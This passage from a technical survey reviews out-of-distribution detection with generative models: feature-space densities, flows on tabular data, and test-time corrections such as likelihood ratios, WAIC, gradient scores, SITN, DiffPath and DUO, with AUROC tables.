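| CIFAR-100, far | 79.4% | 67.2% | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 52.2% | 70.9% | 81.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 63.8% | 77.2% | 93.2% | 90.8% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the density is competitive but never beats the distance to the nearest training examples. On ImageNet-200, it performs close to chance on near outliers, and even a single Gaussian that ignores correlations between features does much better. Järve and colleagues think the diffusion model may have been too small for 200 classes or poorly tuned.

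They conclude from the CIFAR results that better density estimators detect outliers better, but even those results are mixed. A mixture of 30 Gaussians should fit the CIFAR-10 features better than one Gaussian, but its AUROC was lower on both near outliers (62.9%) and far ones (64.8%). The Gaussians' weak results here don't contradict DDU, which fits a separate Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to each class.

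### The choice of encoder

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, tested the same idea on a larger scale. The normal data were ImageNet-1K, which contains photographs in a thousand classes. The outliers were textures, animal and plant species, and two collections of other objects. They fitted a diffusion model to the features of nine pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features. The table shows results for seven of the encoders, with AUROCs averaged over the four outlier collections. Neither score uses the labels of the normal data.

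| Encoder | Type | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer, trained on labels | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| Swin | Transformer, trained on labels | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-50d | Convolutional, trained on labels | 83.2% | 89.7% |
| BiT | Convolutional, trained on labels | 81.7% | 85.2% |
| DINOv2 | Transformer, trained without labels | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| DINO | Transformer, trained without labels | 87.2% | 87.3% |
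| MAE | Transformer, trained without labels | 63.8% | 66.6% |

The choice of encoder affects the results far more than the choice of method. With ViT, giving the diffusion model class labels raised the average to 96.4%, slightly above the 96.2% of the best of nine competing methods. With convolutional encoders, the density trailed the nearest-neighbour score by 3 to 7 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that these encoders need a bigger diffusion model because they produce more features, at least 2,048 compared with ViT's 768.

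Fitting the density to learned features doesn't always remove the inversion. With features from MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, the density's AUROC against the species photographs was 41.4%. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC was 48.0%, also below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the features, rather than the density model, caused the inversion.

ViT's high score also needs careful interpretation because the model was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. That collection has about 21,000 categories, so the training rewarded distinctions that a classifier for the thousand normal classes doesn't need. A detector trained only on the normal data lacks this advantage. Relevant pretraining mattered even more clearly on microscope images of tissue, where healthy samples were the normal data and tumours were the outliers. The density scored 89.4% on features from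 an encoder trained on tissue images and 61.3% on features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

Ding and colleagues also trained diffusion models of various sizes and training lengths on DINOv2's features, and those with better likelihoods on normal data detected outliers better. Li and colleagues found the opposite when they modelled each ImageNet class's ResNet-50 features with a Gaussian. As they blended the fitted covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, the fit to normal data worsened and detection steadily improved. These results are compatible because an undertrained diffusion model is wrong in many ways, whereas the blending only reduces the weight of directions in which the features hardly vary. Such directions also dominate likelihoods over pixels.

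### The wrong-question objection

Li and colleagues argue more generally that a feature-based detector determines whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, while the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. They argue that no adjustment to the score can remove this mismatch, and they divide the resulting errors into two kinds.

The first is indistinguishable features, as with the cats and dogs. To measure it, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the features of ImageNet photographs from those of outliers. Real detectors don't have the outliers' features in advance, but even with this advantage the classifier made errors on difficult outliers. With features from the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was still more than 5 points below 100%. A nonlinear detector could in principle separate features that a linear one can't,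 so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses the features.

The second kind of error comes from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that were best for detecting a given set of outliers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions differed between sets, and the 32 chosen for one collection of unfamiliar objects worsened detection of textures and species. A user who doesn't know which outliers to expect can't make this selection.

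A lower limit on the extractor's slope helps, at best, with only the first kind of error. It forces the extractor to keep differences that classification doesn't need, and many of those will be irrelevant to the outliers that turn up. This dilemma was already present in van Amersfoort and colleagues' planet example.

Like the learnability theorems of Fang and colleagues, the objection rules out a guarantee but not good performance on the outliers a user is likely to meet. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes if one has to use a supervised network, which fits the large differences between encoders in Ding's results.

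### Flows on tables

In tabular data, each row is a case and each column a measurement, such as a patient's blood pressure or the size of a payment. People usually choose the columns because they matter, so a table often needs no learned features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested flows on two tables and found that outliers had lower likelihoods than normal data on average, but that the two sets of likelihoods overlapped considerably. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, object that overlap alone proves little, because the outliers may simply be hard to detect by any method.

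They therefore define a counterintuitive failure by comparison with other detectors. Let $A_0$ be the AUROC of the likelihood and $A_1, \ldots, A_k$ those of $k$ competing methods. A failure occurs if

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\#\{i : A_i > A_0\} > \beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{i:\,A_i > A_0}(A_i - A_0) > \gamma.$$

Most competitors must outperform the likelihood, each by a substantial margin. Kim and colleagues tried $\beta$ from 8/13 to 12/13 and $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.6.

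The second condition is lenient because it considers only the narrowest win over the likelihood. If the likelihood scored 10%, twelve competitors 95% and a thirteenth 10.1%, the result would not count as a failure. Kim and colleagues also tried using the average or the largest win, and their conclusions didn't change. The largest margin by which any competitor beat the flow on any tabular dataset was 16.6 points, so nothing like the inversion on CIFAR-10 against SVHN occurred.

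The experiments used all 47 tables in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. The flow was NICE, an early constant-volume design. It trained on half of the normal rows, and the test set contained the other half and all the anomalies.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Average rank | Share of tables ranked 9th or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 85.75% | 3.74 | 6% |
| DRL (2025) | 83.63% | 5.04 | 9% |
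| ICL | 82.08% | 5.70 | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 81.69% | 6.11 | 26% |
| NeuTraLAD | 80.81% | 6.17 | 30% |

These are the five best of the fourteen methods. Kim and colleagues chose each one's settings to maximise mean AUROC over the same tables, which requires labelled anomalies, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

The flow's AUROC was below 60% on five datasets: yeast, WPBC, vertebral, ALOI and speech. It was below 50%, the level of random guessing, only on yeast, where it scored 46.5%. Seven of the thirteen competitors did better on yeast, one of them by only 0.02 points. Eight competitors were also below 50% and the best reached 63.2%, so the dataset is hard for almost every method.

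Kim and colleagues also fitted the flow to ten sets of features that pretrained networks had computed from images and text. It beat the six other deep-learning methods on all but the IMDb film reviews. Its AUROC was 95.3% on CIFAR-10 features. On SVHN features it was only 58.4%, though still higher than the other methods achieved, and on IMDb it was 50.1%, about what random guessing would give.

### Dimension and correlation

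Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for the flow's success on tables. One is that most tables have fewer than 100 columns, and so far fewer dimensions than images. They extend the entropy identity to show that when it implies an inversion even for a perfect model, a lower bound on the normal data's average log-likelihood lead falls in proportion to the number of dimensions. Under further assumptions, the highest possible AUROC falls too.

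Low dimension gives less protection against inversion than this suggests. If the normal data again follow a standard Gaussian and the outliers have half its standard deviation, the true density has an AUROC of 30% in one dimension, 20% in two and 2% in ten. A table with ten columns would therefore show a severe inversion if its anomalies were concentrated inside the normal data in this way.

Kim and colleagues' own experiment with images is consistent with this. They reduced images to a fixed number of roughly independent components and trained a RealNVP on those components.

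| Normal data and outliers | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 23.1% | 29.8% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 8.4% | 20.4% | 34.9% |
| CelebA against SVHN | 12.1% | 27.5% | 47.1% |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 99.3% | 91.4% | 86.2% |

Fewer dimensions weaken the inversion, as the theory predicts. But the outliers still rank above the normal data with 30 components in all three pairs that were initially inverted, and many tables have at least 30 columns.

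The other explanation is that columns in a table depend on one another less than neighbouring pixels do. To measure this, Kim and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of directions in which the data really vary, and divide it by the number of columns or pixel values. The ratio is at most 2% for four image collections (0.4% for CIFAR-10) and between 39% and 81% for the four tables they list. They report that 82% of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower have a ratio below 50%. Without the corresponding share for the 19 tables on which it ranked first or second, we can't conclude from this that a low ratio makes the flow worse.

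The pretrained image features do not fit this explanation well. The CIFAR-10 features have an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23 out of 512, a ratio of 4.5%, which is much closer to the ratios for images than to those for the listed tables. Yet the flow detects anomalies in these features very well. It performs poorly on the SVHN features, which have a similar ratio of 3.5%.

Both explanations concern the normal data, but an inversion also depends on where the anomalies lie. Kim and colleagues also ran the typicality test on the tables, and it did worse than plain likelihood on every overall measure. Because that test also flags unusually high likelihoods, it should have helped if many anomalies were in high-density regions. The simplest interpretation is that anomalies in tables mostly have extreme or unusual combinations of values that place them outside the normal data, in the low-density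 regions that Bishop's rule flags.

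## Correcting the likelihood at test time

When a density over pixels assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs, one can also leave the trained model unchanged and compute a different score from it. The optimal score, $q(x)/p(x)$, requires the unknown outlier density $q$, so each correction replaces $q$ with an assumption about outliers. The typicality test assumes that outliers have unusually high or low likelihoods. The test that adds local intrinsic dimension assumes that high-likelihood outliers are simpler than normal data.

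### Dividing by a second density

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the inversion to background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a handwritten digit. They treat an image as a background $x_B$ and an independent content part $x_C$. They then train a second model, $p_0$, on copies of the normal images in which random values replace some of the pixels. The replacement should destroy the content but keep the general look of the background. If both models give the background the same probability, it cancels:

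$$\log p(x) - \log p_0(x) = \log p(x_C) - \log p_0(x_C).$$

The likelihood ratio improved detection on images and genomic sequences. But Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) point out in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* that both models have to capture the background equally well. In a 32×32 colour image, a mismatch of 0.1 bits per dimension leaves 213 nats of background in the score. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues add in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* that uniform random pixels bring back the dependence on coordinates that a likelihood ratio should remove.

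Serrà and colleagues avoid training a second model. They found that an image's likelihood correlates strongly with how far a lossless compressor can shrink it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes an experiment in which they started from random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels, and the simpler images got higher likelihoods. Their score subtracts the compressed size $c(x)$, in bits per dimension, from the negative log-likelihood in the same units:

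$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - c(x).$$

A file of $b$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-b}$, so this is again a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the background model. Nalisnick's Glow gives house numbers an average log-likelihood 1.075 bits per dimension higher than photographs, so the order reverses only if house numbers compress, on average, to more than 1.075 bits per dimension less than photographs.

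The method assumes that simplicity changes the file size and the likelihood by the same amount. When this assumption is false, the correction can make detection much worse. With CelebA faces as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, Bomatter and colleagues found that subtracting the PNG size lowered the AUROC of a flow-matching model from 72.8% to 22.4%. Many kinds of data also have no suitable compressor.

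### Training more than once

The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed for this purpose in 2018, needs several models trained from different random weights. It subtracts the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \operatorname{mean}_k \log p_k(x) - \operatorname{var}_k \log p_k(x).$$

A low WAIC value indicates an outlier, on the assumption that the models disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. When Bomatter and colleagues trained five flow-matching models on CIFAR-10, the variances for photographs and house numbers overlapped heavily, and the AUROC was 33.2%. They suspect that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow, the model used in the original work. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports an AUROC of 76.0% for WAIC with Glow on the same pair, which fits that explanation. The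 formula also depends on the units, because switching from nats to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 but the variance by 2.08.

Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit introduced in 2020, trains the model a little further on the test input alone and measures the gain:

$$R(x) = \log p_{\theta^*(x)}(x) - \log p_\theta(x),$$

where $\theta^*(x)$ are the parameters after the extra training. The assumption is that the model is already close to its best on normal inputs, so they have little to gain. But a flexible density can raise the likelihood of any single input without limit by putting a spike on it. The score therefore depends on how many training steps one allows and which parameters may change. Each test input also needs its own training run.

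A parameter gradient measures nearly the same thing with less computation. A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient raises the log-likelihood by about $\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\|^2$, so an input with a long gradient has much to gain. (Approximate mass uses the gradient with respect to the pixels instead.) Dauncey and colleagues found that gradient sizes differ by orders of magnitude between layers, which lets a few layers dominate the total. In theory, the Fisher information matrix corrects for this, but for their Glow, with 44 million parameters, it would take up about 7,700 terabytes. They compute one number per layer instead,

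$$f_j(x) = \|\nabla_{\theta_j} \log p_\theta(x)\|^2,$$

fit a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ to $\log f_j$ on held-out normal images, and add up the layers:

$$S(x) = -\sum_j \log \mathcal{N}\big(\log f_j(x);\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2\big).$$

The score treats the layers as independent and assumes that outliers produce gradients of unusual size in some of them. With Glow, it beat the typicality test on most pairs of datasets. For a model trained on traffic signs, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 34.7% to 98.6%. The score failed most clearly with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC against SVHN was 55.7%, compared with 90.1% for the typicality test. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having 1,353 layers, compared with the diffusion model's 276. Neither score worked well on a VAE that generated poor samples.

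### Modelling several statistics together

Density of states estimation (DoSE), the method of Morningstar and colleagues, computes several statistics $T_j$ for each input. It fits a one-dimensional density $k_j$, in effect a smoothed histogram, to each statistic on the training data:

$$S(x) = -\sum_j \log k_j(T_j(x)).$$

In a flow, DoSE's statistics are the log-likelihood, the latent log-density and the volume term. The log-likelihood is the sum of the other two, so there are only two separate measurements. DoSE assumes that outliers have a rare value for at least one statistic. Like the typicality test, it therefore flags some normal photographs with plain backgrounds, as Bomatter and colleagues found.

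Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take many more statistics from one model. A probabilistic circuit builds a joint distribution out of sums and products of simple ones, and each of its nodes gives a probability for some subset of the variables. The test compares the average node probabilities of a batch with the averages expected under the circuit's own distribution. The expected averages can be computed exactly, so the test needs no held-out normal data. The theory requires every node's value to lie between 0 and 1. Densities can exceed 1, so the method covers only discrete variables. It also tests batches rather than single inputs.

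### Testing the noise behind an image

Bomatter and colleagues drop the likelihood altogether and examine the latent vector. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), has five steps:

1. Train a continuous flow on normal images by flow matching. The network sees mixtures $(1-t)z + tx$ of Gaussian noise $z$ and an image $x$, and learns to predict the direction $x - z$.
2. Run the flow backwards from a test image to obtain its noise vector.
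3. Treat the vector's 3,072 values as draws from a single standard Gaussian. Sort them and compare their distribution with the Gaussian's using the Anderson–Darling statistic.
4. Test whether the values are independent. Compute the vector's power spectrum, the strength of each frequency in it, and divide the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean.
5. Convert both statistics to quantiles among held-out normal images, and use the larger quantile as the anomaly score.

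The Anderson–Darling statistic for sorted values $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(D)}$ is

$$A = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. It grows if the values have the wrong mean, spread or shape. For independent Gaussian values, the ratio in the fourth step is about 1. A repeated pattern concentrates the power in a few frequencies and pushes the ratio well above 1.

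In the earlier example of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, a perfect flow can leave every input unchanged. The average of an input's squared latent values is then 0.25 for the narrow outliers, while for in-distribution inputs it has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.026. The Anderson–Darling test therefore separates the two almost perfectly. SITN also detects the vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ whose entries alternate between two numbers, which a test of length alone would accept.

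However, the flow maps the distribution of normal images to Gaussian noise, which guarantees nothing about the noise vector of a single outlier. Suppose one applies a fixed random rotation to the noise before it enters the flow. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so the new model generates the same images and gives each one the same likelihood. But the rotation would scramble almost any pattern in an outlier's noise vector into something that looks like independent Gaussian values, and both tests would respond to little except the vector's length. SITN therefore depends on training to find a flow that carries the spatial structure of unfamiliar images into their noise. The flows that Bomatter and colleagues trained often do this, with some outliers producing checkerboard patterns in the noise and others producing flat patches.

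### Results on six pairs

Bomatter and colleagues trained one model on each of three datasets and compared the corrections on these models, except that WAIC used ensembles of five. They shrank all CelebA images to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Normal data | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | File size | WAIC | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 33.2% | 80.2% | 94.6% |
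| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 42.1% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 43.2% | 67.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 72.9% | 74.5% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 99.5% | 88.4% | 73.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 22.4% | 60.9% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 65.6% | 7.7% | 44.9% | 77.6% | 98.6% |

Plain likelihood fails in the same direction with these models as it did with Glow, although they are much newer. The file-size correction helps when CIFAR-10 is the normal data but makes detection worse in the other four rows. SITN scores best in five rows and is 0.3 points behind plain likelihood in the sixth. Its 67.1% on CIFAR-10 against CelebA is the best score in that row but still weak.

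They also tested 19 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 images. SITN averaged 85%, DoSE 78%, typicality 69% and likelihood 59%. SITN's lowest scores were on reduced contrast (60%) and fog (64%), and typicality and DoSE both beat it on contrast. Likelihood beat SITN on Gaussian noise, 100% to 91%.

SITN also handles large plain backgrounds poorly. The flow fails to turn them into Gaussian noise even in CIFAR-10 photographs, so SITN flags some normal images for the same flat patches that help it detect outliers. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the UNet architecture is the cause.

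To control false positives, they split the $n$ held-out normal images in half. One half supplies the quantiles of the two statistics, and the other supplies the quantiles of the combined score. The detector then flags the top share $\alpha$. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of held-out images, the true false positive rate is at most

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

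With the 5,000 validation images for CIFAR-10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the two extra terms add 14.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be almost 20% when the nominal rate is 5%. The bound is looser than necessary, because once the first half has fixed the two sets of quantiles, the second half alone keeps the error to about 2.7 points, apart from ties. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the measured rate was close to the nominal one. Any anomaly score can be calibrated in the same way.

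### Measuring the path to the noise

Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, look at the route from image to noise instead of its end point. Their method, DiffPath, uses one diffusion model for every detection task, even if its training images came from somewhere else. It follows the probability-flow equation from the image to the noise and records the network's noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ at each step. After a change of variables, this prediction is the velocity of the path, and its rate of change reflects the path's curvature. The simplest version of DiffPath uses one number,

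$$\sqrt{\sum_t \big\|\partial_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2}.$$

The method fits a density to a single number computed from each normal image and flags inputs for which that density is low. With a model trained on ImageNet, it reached an AUROC of 96.5% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 9.1% for the likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. A six-dimensional version combines velocity and curvature.

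The theory supports the method less strongly than these figures do. Heng and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions equals a weighted average, along the path, of the squared difference between their two noise predictions, but DiffPath has only one network and records only the *length* of its output. In their toy example, data from a Gaussian with mean $a$ and unit variance follow a path whose speed is proportional to $\|a\|$. This measure therefore cannot distinguish two such Gaussians with means $a$ and $-a$, however far apart they are. The method assumes that outliers differ from normal data in how fast their paths move or how sharply they turn, and that a network trained on other images can measure this.

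Resizing alone can produce such a difference. CelebA photographs have more pixels than CIFAR-10 images, so a comparison has to enlarge one set or shrink the other. Bomatter and colleagues report that DiffPath's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when Heng and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502, close to chance, when they shrank the CelebA images. Enlarging blurs images, and the detector had relied on that blur to separate the two sets. Shrinking is safer, but the filter may still differ from the one used to produce the CIFAR-10 images.

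Detection also depends on which images the shared model was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar score with only five steps, taking 55 milliseconds per image. On blood cells of unfamiliar types, a model trained on ImageNet had an AUROC of 59.7%, compared with 88.6% for one trained on normal blood cells and 89.6% for one trained on a larger collection of tissue images. On chest X-rays with pneumonia, the ImageNet model had an AUROC of 45.6% and the tissue model 86.8%. Pooling all the colour medical datasets lowered the blood-cell AUROC to 77.5%. For everyday photographs, *Zero Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that faces from CelebA often make a better training set than the more varied ImageNet.

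Path statistics may not carry over to flow matching. According to *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026), flow-matching models without extra regularisation send unfamiliar inputs along straight, efficient paths that look just like those of valid inputs.

### Likelihood and path features for molecules

Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, found a likelihood inversion outside images, in three-dimensional structures of small molecules bound to proteins. They held out seven protein families from training as outliers. Most of these families had lower likelihoods than the training data, but the carbonic anhydrases had higher ones. The molecules bound to that family are unusually small, so this looks like the same tendency for simple inputs to get higher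 likelihoods.

Another 18 features describe the path from each structure to the noise, including how far it departs from a straight line, how abruptly it accelerates and how strongly nearby points diverge. With these and the likelihood, the AUROC was 95.1% for the carbonic anhydrases and ranged from 63.9% for a group of transporter proteins to 96.3% for HIV proteases. Likelihood was still the most informative single feature.

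The score is a ratio of two densities, one fitted to normal structures and the other to outliers. The method therefore needs examples of outliers, although Graber and colleagues call it unsupervised, and these examples give it an advantage over the image detectors above. For the transporters, a standard anomaly detector reached 91.9% using the features of a separate network that predicts how strongly molecules bind. That figure is somewhat inflated, since it comes from the best of five detectors for each protein family.

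### Combining reconstruction error with sensitivity

Diffusion models also offer a score that needs no likelihood. One adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and measures the squared error of the result. Javid and colleagues prove that this score can be inverted for much the same reason as the likelihood. Let $D_p$ and $D_q$ be the best possible denoisers for normal data and outliers, and $V_p$ and $V_q$ their average errors on their own data. If the detector uses $D_p$, the average error on outliers exceeds that on normal data by

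$$V_q - V_p + \mathbb{E}_q\,\|D_p - D_q\|^2.$$

The last term is never negative and measures the mismatch between the denoisers, much as the divergence does in the entropy identity. If outliers are easy enough to denoise, $V_q - V_p$ outweighs this term. Javid and colleagues estimated that, for house numbers against CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage outliers gain from being easier to denoise.

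Their detector, DUO, adds a measure of sensitivity. Imagine normal data on two parallel sheets, with outliers halfway between them. Under heavy noise, the denoiser can't tell which sheet an input came from and predicts the middle, so it reconstructs the outliers very well. But a small nudge in the middle changes which sheet is more likely, and the network's response is therefore strongest there. DUO nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how one internal layer responds, and adds up the strength of the three strongest patterns of response. After standardising both scores on normal images, it combines them:

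$$S(x) = \gamma\, z_{\text{reconstruction}}(x) + (1-\gamma)\, z_{\text{sensitivity}}(x).$$

To choose the layer without access to outliers, Javid and colleagues use rotated and flipped copies of normal images in their place, and pick the layer whose sensitivity best separates the copies from the originals. This assumes that a layer that responds to these altered images will also respond to the outliers it meets at test time. They also set $\gamma$ from normal data.

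The table gives AUROCs for seven of the twelve pairs. EigenScore, an earlier method, measures the spread of the clean images that could have produced a given noisy image.

| Normal data | Outliers | Likelihood | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 54.5% | 72.9% | 81.0% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 59.9% | 88.5% | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 55.8% | 55.4% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
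| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 48.0% | 47.5% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 48.4% | 88.7% | 42.7% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 63.6% | 32.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 75.3% | 96.4% | 88.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean of all twelve pairs | | 58.4% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 89.7% |

DUO has the best average and takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. Each test used 500 normal images and 500 outliers, so differences of about a point are within the sampling error. The likelihood column is a doubtful baseline. Heng's and Bomatter's models scored 9.1% and 10.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With the datasets swapped, Bomatter's scored 98.0%, while Javid and colleagues report 63.5%. They may have computed a different quantity under the same name.

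DUO is weakest on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where it does little better than chance. DiffPath reaches 88.7% on that pair, but its shared model was trained on CelebA, so its training data included faces like the outliers.
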